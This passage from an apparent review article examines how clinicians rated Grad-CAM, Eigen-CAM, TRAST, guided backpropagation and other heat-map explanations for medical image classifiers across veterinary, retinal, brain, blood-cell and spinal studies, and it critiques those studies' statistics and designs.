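| EigenGradCAM | 3.31 | 3.00 | 3.14 | 2.57 |
| Eigen-CAM | 3.11 | 3.25 | 3.17 | 2.52 |
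| Grad-CAM++ | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.81 | 2.51 |
| Score-CAM | 2.33 | 3.36 | 3.03 | 2.40 |
| Ablation-CAM | 2.33 | 2.28 | 2.36 | 2.24 |
| HiResCAM | 2.67 | 1.81 | 2.44 | 2.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.11 | 2.11 | 2.31 | 2.07 |
| XGrad-CAM | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.67 | 1.86 |

Eleven methods make 55 pairs, so a few pairs would differ significantly by chance. Dusza and colleagues corrected for this within each finding using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. After the correction, Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM were still significantly ahead of Grad-CAM for the alveolar pattern, with adjusted p-values of 0.00011 and 0.00022. For cardiomegaly, Eigen-CAM was significantly ahead of Grad-CAM (p = 0.008), but Score-CAM was not. Ablation-CAM never differed significantly from Grad-CAM, as expected in a network that ends in average pooling.

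These p-values are probably too small. Each average seems to come from 36 scores, with three vets rating six X-rays on two criteria. The p-values appear to have been calculated as if all 36 scores were independent, but the colour and location scores agreed so closely that they are nearly the same measurement taken twice. If the two criteria were averaged first, the differences for the alveolar pattern would probably remain significant, but Eigen-CAM's lead for cardiomegaly might not.

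The table also provides a check on the vets' consistency, because Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM should all give the same map at the last layer of a ResNet-18. XGrad-CAM weights the gradients by the activations before averaging them, but this doesn't change the average when the gradients are equal, as they are there. Yet the three methods' scores differed by 0.6 to 0.8 points for each of the three findings, and the difference between Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM for the alveolar pattern was significant. Either the vets scored identical maps differently, or the maps differed for a reason that Dusza and colleagues don't mention. For the alveolar pattern, Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM led Grad-CAM by 1.25 and 1.14 points, which is more than this discrepancy. For cardiomegaly, Eigen-CAM led Grad-CAM by 1.00 points but HiResCAM by only 0.44.

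Agreement between the vets was modest, with Kendall's tau ranging from 0.12 to 0.38 depending on the method. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of items that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that two vets ordered 56% of pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.38 means 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The vets' choices of favourites were less clear-cut than the averages. They picked Score-CAM most often, but only 31 times each for colour and location, about a fifth of the 162 choices for each criterion. When Dusza and colleagues ranked the methods by the absolute scores of the chosen favourites, XGrad-CAM came first, although it had the lowest average similarity. They conclude that no method substantially improved the vets' diagnostic confidence, which may be true, but the questionnaire they describe has no question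 about confidence.

### Why a class-agnostic map can please experts

Eigen-CAM came second even though its map doesn't depend on the finding in question. Each section of the questionnaire covered one named finding, which may explain the ranking. If a dog has a greatly enlarged heart, the heart probably dominates the network's feature maps, and Eigen-CAM marks whatever dominates them. A vet who sees a bright patch on the heart under the heading "cardiomegaly" can't tell that the map would be the same under any other heading.

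A radiograph with two findings would be a better test, because Eigen-CAM produces the same map for both, and a vet who saw the maps side by side should object. Many X-rays in the collection had several findings, but Dusza and colleagues don't report such a comparison. For pleural effusion, Eigen-CAM was rated no better than Grad-CAM, with averages of 2.22 and 2.25 respectively.

Eigen-CAM may also have trouble with small findings. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) found Eigen-CAM's maps less plausible than those of other methods and attributed this to the principal components, which give a broad picture of the image and can miss a small lesion.

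### The opposite ranking on retinal scans

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) produces cross-sectional images of the retina that show its layers. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026) trained a Swin Transformer to classify scans as normal or as showing one of five retinal diseases. It correctly classified 91.8% of 306 scans from an eye institute whose images they hadn't used in training.

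The evaluation had two phases. In the first, one ophthalmologist and one AI specialist from the research team each scored 100 heat maps per method, from 0 to 4. They took marks off when a map was diffuse, strayed outside the retina or highlighted the background. These are the average scores for six of the twelve variants:

| Method | Ophthalmologist | AI specialist |
|---|---|---|
| TRAST | 3.38 | 3.25 |
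| Grad-CAM++ | 3.14 | 2.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.26 | 2.88 |
| HiResCAM | 2.24 | 1.88 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Score-CAM | 1.55 | 1.03 |

Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM ranked lowest of the twelve variants, whereas the vets had ranked both above Grad-CAM. The two raters agreed fairly well on the order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.58. But this tau compares averages over 100 maps, which hide disagreements about single maps, so it isn't comparable with the vets' agreement.

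The low scores may have more to do with how Maliagkani and colleagues applied Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM than with the absence of gradients. To save time, they used only 64 channels for Score-CAM. They also took the feature maps for both methods from the network's final normalisation layer, but used a search to pick the layer for the Grad-CAM variants. Values in a normalisation layer can be negative, so Eigen-CAM's weights can have mixed signs. Because the overall sign of a principal component is arbitrary, the Eigen-CAM map could come out inverted, with the background bright and the lesion dark.

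The second phase compared only TRAST, Grad-CAM++ and CGFM, which combines Grad-CAM with a map of how much each part of the scan differs from the whole. Seven retina specialists, seven general ophthalmologists and seven residents rated how well each map fitted the network's diagnosis on ten scans, again from 0 to 4. TRAST averaged 2.49, Grad-CAM++ 1.67 and CGFM 1.41. TRAST's lead over Grad-CAM++ was significant after correction (p = 0.010), and the three groups' scores didn't differ significantly.

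The 21 doctors disagreed considerably. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the methods in the same order, was 0.34, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.3 between two doctors. Four of the doctors also rated 20 more scans, on which Grad-CAM++ sometimes ranked first, mostly for macular swelling and macular holes.

Maliagkani and colleagues developed TRAST themselves, but they didn't tell the doctors that one of the methods was new. The network represents each patch of the scan as a list of numbers. TRAST compares each list with the average list for the whole scan and marks the patches that differ most. This calculation doesn't use the diagnosis, so the best-rated method was class-agnostic. Each scan in the study had a single diagnosis, and in a retina with one disease the most unusual patches are likely to be the diseased ones, so a map of unusual patches can fit the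 network's diagnosis very well without explaining it.

Maliagkani and colleagues think the doctors preferred TRAST because its maps were broad but stayed on the retina. Grad-CAM++ maps were sharper but had scattered spots in places that made no anatomical sense. They say the ratings show clinical plausibility but don't confirm that a map reflects how the network reached its prediction.

### Good marks for guided backpropagation

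Clinicians rate guided backpropagation highly, although it has done poorly at distinguishing between classes. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, Singh, Balaji and colleagues (2020) asked ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists to rate 13 methods on 60 OCT scans. The network, an Inception v3, classified scans as normal or as having one of three retinal diseases with 99.3% accuracy. The clinicians scored each map from 0 (no relevance) to 5 (fully relevant), and the researchers adjusted the scores for how strict each clinician was overall.

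| Method | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Deep Taylor | 3.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.29 |
| SHAP | 3.23 to 3.26 |
| Plain gradient | 2.44 |
| Deconvnet | 2.32 |
| Occlusion | 1.71 |

Deep Taylor is related to layer-wise relevance propagation, and SHAP approximates Shapley values. The study included no class activation maps, so it can't show whether the clinicians would have preferred Grad-CAM.

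The clinicians said they liked Deep Taylor because it covered more of the diseased area, though they noticed that nearly all the methods mainly marked boundaries. SHAP also marked the inside of a swelling, but they rated it lower because it covered only part of the swelling. Boundaries are clinically relevant on an OCT scan. Doctors recognise drusen, for example, by the bumps that form where these deposits push up one of the retina's layers. A method that copies the edges of the image will therefore mark drusen regardless of what the network has learned. Singh and colleagues raise this problem with guided backpropagation.

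The display may also have influenced the ratings. Several of the lower-rated methods showed negative evidence in blue, which looked like noise and distracted some clinicians. Deep Taylor shows only positive evidence. A plain gradient map might have scored better if Singh and colleagues had hidden its negative values.

For most pairs of clinicians, the correlation between their ratings was around 0.5. It reached 0.76 for one pair and was slightly negative for two others, both of which included an optometrist with relatively little experience of OCT.

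Jin and colleagues got a similar result for guided backpropagation on brain scans. They trained a network to distinguish low-grade from high-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from four kinds of MRI scan per patient. Five neurosurgery residents and one fellow rated 16 kinds of heat map by how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement. On a scale from 0 to 1, SmoothGrad averaged 0.7, guided backpropagation 0.6, Guided Grad-CAM 0.1 and Grad-CAM 0.0. The 16 did not include gradient-free class activation maps, but occlusion, which also uses no gradients, scored 0.6.

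Grad-CAM produced the same map for all four kinds of scan, because the network merges them in its first layer and a map from a deep layer can't show which kind mattered. The doctors cared a great deal about this distinction, and one said that 90% of the time spent reading such an MRI goes on T1C, the scan taken with a contrast agent. On average, only 2% of the Grad-CAM map's strength was inside the tumour.

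These ratings cover only two patients, one graded correctly and one incorrectly, and the doctors hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.16. The ranking of the methods could easily change with other patients or doctors.

### A test with known evidence

Jin and colleagues also built a test in which they knew what the network had used. They generated artificial brain scans with round or irregular tumours and trained a second network to tell the two shapes apart. The tumour's shape always matched the correct label on the T1C scans, but only 70% of the time on the FLAIR scans. When the two scans showed different shapes, the network's answer matched the T1C scan 99% of the time. A faithful map should therefore mark the tumour on T1C.

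Guided backpropagation did best by this measure, with 49% of its T1C map's strength inside the tumour, followed by Guided Grad-CAM with 42%, SmoothGrad with 3% and Grad-CAM with 2%. The method that the doctors had rated highest was among the worst here, but they had rated maps of a different network on real scans. Guided backpropagation had an advantage because the network had to recognise a shape, and the evidence for a shape lies along its edges. The test had only one tumour and one question, so it didn't show whether the map would change with the class.

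### Whether a plausible map signals a correct prediction

Five of the six doctors in Jin and colleagues' survey said they would look at heat maps to verify the AI's decisions. That would work if maps of correct predictions looked more plausible than maps of wrong ones. Six doctors couldn't rate enough maps to test this, so Jin and colleagues designed a score to stand in for them:

$$\text{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\, p_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

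Here $p_m$ is the share of the map's strength on scan type m that falls inside the tumour, and $\varphi_m$ is the importance of the tumour on that scan type for the network's accuracy, calculated as a Shapley value. MSFI stands for modality-specific feature importance. If T1C has an importance of 0.8, FLAIR 0.2 and the other two scan types zero, a map with 60% of its strength inside the tumour on T1C and 10% on FLAIR scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. With the two percentages swapped, it scores 0.20.

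For 12 of the 16 methods, including Grad-CAM, the scores of correct and wrong predictions differed significantly. They didn't for the other four, including guided backpropagation. But even where the difference was significant, the scores overlapped so much that a doctor could hardly tell from a single map whether the prediction was correct.

A hypothetical example illustrates how little such a signal helps. The network was right about 88% of the time. Suppose that 60% of its correct predictions and 40% of its wrong ones had plausible maps. A prediction would then have a 92% chance of being right if its map was plausible and an 83% chance if it was not. A doctor who rejected every prediction with an implausible map would reject mostly correct ones.

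The score is an imperfect substitute for a doctor's judgement, since its correlation with the six doctors' ratings was only 0.43. Jin and colleagues also observed that the doctors tended to assume a map showed exactly how the model had decided, and that they accepted or rejected the model's suggestion according to how plausible the map looked.

### Trust in wrong predictions about blood cells

In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) directly asked haematopathologists, who diagnose blood diseases under the microscope, about trust. Their classifier averages the outputs of three networks and sorts images of single cells into nine types with about 99% accuracy. They also averaged the networks' Grad-CAM maps.

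Three haematopathologists with 8 to 15 years of experience each rated 50 maps. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.3 for whether the map focused on relevant parts of the cell, 4.0 for overall usefulness, and 3.6 for whether it gave enough information for a diagnosis. Only one rater saw each image, so nobody can calculate how far the raters agreed. A difference between two groups of cells could also come from one rater being stricter than another. The study tested only Grad-CAM, so these high ratings are not evidence that it is better than the alternatives.

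It is also easy for a heat map to look plausible on a single-cell image, because the cell is the only object of interest. On average, 95% of the map's strength fell inside the cell, but the raters might also have approved of a map that marked the middle of every image.

The raters said that the map increased their trust in the prediction in 86.7% of the 150 cases. Fifteen of the predictions were wrong. Mehmood and colleagues report that the raters lowered their trust for nine of these and kept or raised it for the other six. But they also report that trust fell in only 1.3% of all cases, or two of the 150, so these figures can't all be right.

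Even without this contradiction, the nine cases wouldn't show that Grad-CAM exposes errors, because the raters had seen the correct label before they answered the question about trust. Learning that a prediction is wrong is a good reason to trust it less, whatever the map looks like. The six cases of unchanged or increased trust are more worrying, since the raters found the map reassuring even though they knew the prediction was wrong.

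### Diagnosing with heat maps

Only a reader study can show whether a heat map helps doctors reach the right diagnosis. In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) had eight spine surgeons and eight musculoskeletal radiologists look for fractures on 18 spinal X-rays. All 16 doctors saw the AI's prediction and a heat map for every case, and the study compared different kinds of Grad-CAM map with one another. A workflow diagram shows an initial judgement before the AI's help, but they report no comparison with it, so their results don't show whether the maps were better than no maps.

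The map came from the network's last convolutional block for nine of the X-rays, and from the block before it, which has a finer grid, for the other nine. The doctors were correct 4.1 percentage points more often with maps from the earlier block. When the AI had predicted a fracture, the difference was 13.4 points. When it had predicted no fracture, the doctors were correct 5.9 points more often with maps from the later block, though this difference wasn't significant after correction.

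In one case of a rare fracture that runs backward through the vertebra, the map from the earlier block marked the bend at the front of the bone where a doctor could spot the fracture. The map from the last block mainly marked the spinous process at the back, which this type of fracture doesn't involve.

The less faithful map may thus have helped the doctors more. This network ends in average pooling, so Grad-CAM shows the evidence for the class exactly when it is computed at the last block, but not at the earlier one. If the network did respond to the spinous process, the map from the last block was accurate, and the network was using the wrong part of the image.

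Half of the doctors saw maps in the usual colours, from blue for unimportant to red for important. The other half saw red maps when the AI predicted a fracture and blue maps when it didn't. A physician in an earlier study had suggested the second scheme as more intuitive, but doctors who used it did worse. The size of the effect is unclear. Famiglini and colleagues report a difference of 4.9 percentage points overall, but 8.3 points for maps from the earlier block and 5.6 for maps from the last. Each block supplied half of the cases, so the overall figure should lie between the figures for the two blocks.

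The p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. Famiglini and colleagues calculated them after enlarging their samples to 100 by drawing repeatedly from the doctors' results. Repeating the answers of 16 doctors doesn't add information, but it shrinks the standard error by a factor of 2.5. The blocks being compared also contained different X-rays. The doctors didn't find one set significantly harder than the other, but with nine cases in each, a couple of easy fractures could produce a difference of 4 points.

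The doctors also rated how useful the maps were, and gave higher ratings when the AI's prediction was correct. A map should be most useful when it helps a doctor notice a wrong prediction, so these maps don't seem to have helped the doctors notice the AI's mistakes. The ratings may simply reflect how much the doctors agreed with the AI.

### Heat maps compared with boxes and text

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, did include a condition without any explanation. They surveyed 28 physicians and five medical students, who saw chest X-rays with an AI diagnosis and eight kinds of explanation, including heat maps, boxes around the disease, written reports and combinations of these. The participants rated each on a scale from 1 to 5:

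| | Heat map | No explanation | Box | Box and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 2.73 | 3.24 | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Complete | 2.03 | 1.85 | 2.91 | 3.91 |
| Speeds up diagnosis | 2.06 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 3.82 |
| Usable in practice | 2.42 | 2.64 | 3.55 | 3.88 |

The heat map scored lower than giving no explanation on every measure except completeness. The participants felt that it would slow them down, though Wagner and Schlippe didn't time them. The participants may have liked the box because it marks a disease the way a colleague would. But a box, like a heat map, can look convincing without reflecting what the classifier used.

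For each kind of explanation, the participants also judged one correct and one false AI diagnosis. Overall, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses, but even with the best-rated combination, a box and a report, 32% of the diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

This suggests that heat maps can accompany misplaced trust, but it is weak evidence that they cause it. Wagner and Schlippe used only two diagnoses per explanation, so the result depends heavily on which X-rays they paired with the heat map. In their published examples, the heat map is shown with a partly collapsed lung and the box with a pneumothorax, and these may not be equally hard to recognise. They also don't say which method produced the heat map, so the result isn't evidence against Grad-CAM in particular. A stronger design would show the same X-ray and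 the same false diagnosis to two groups of doctors, one with the map and one without.

### Grading regions by importance

A heat map gives every part of an image a value, but none of these studies asked clinicians to rate the importance of each part. The vets came closest when they judged whether a map's red, yellow and blue matched the importance of the areas they covered. However, they gave one colour score for the whole map, and it hardly differed from their score for location.

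In the blood-cell study, a senior haematopathologist outlined five diagnostic features, such as granules and chromatin pattern, on 100 cells. Grad-CAM's strength correlated with these outlines at 0.89 for eosinophil granules but only 0.38 for neutrophil cytoplasm volume. Like other expert masks, the outlines don't show how much each feature counts towards the diagnosis. The same limit applies to the areas of clinical attention marked in *A transfer learning-based multimodal neural network combining metadata and multiple medical images*, a glaucoma study. Grad-CAM overlapped with those areas much better than Score-CAM or Ablation-CAM did.

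Eye tracking gives graded values for the parts of an image without asking clinicians to rate them. *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions* recorded where clinicians looked on photographs of people's faces and averaged the gaze of those who had recognised the condition. The resulting heat map of human attention can be cut off at a low or a high threshold and compared with the network's saliency map. An earlier version, *Human and computer attention in assessing genetic conditions*, describes visible differences between the two kinds of map. But gaze is an uncertain measure of importance, because a clinician may look for a long time at an irrelevant feature and only glance at the one that decides the diagnosis.
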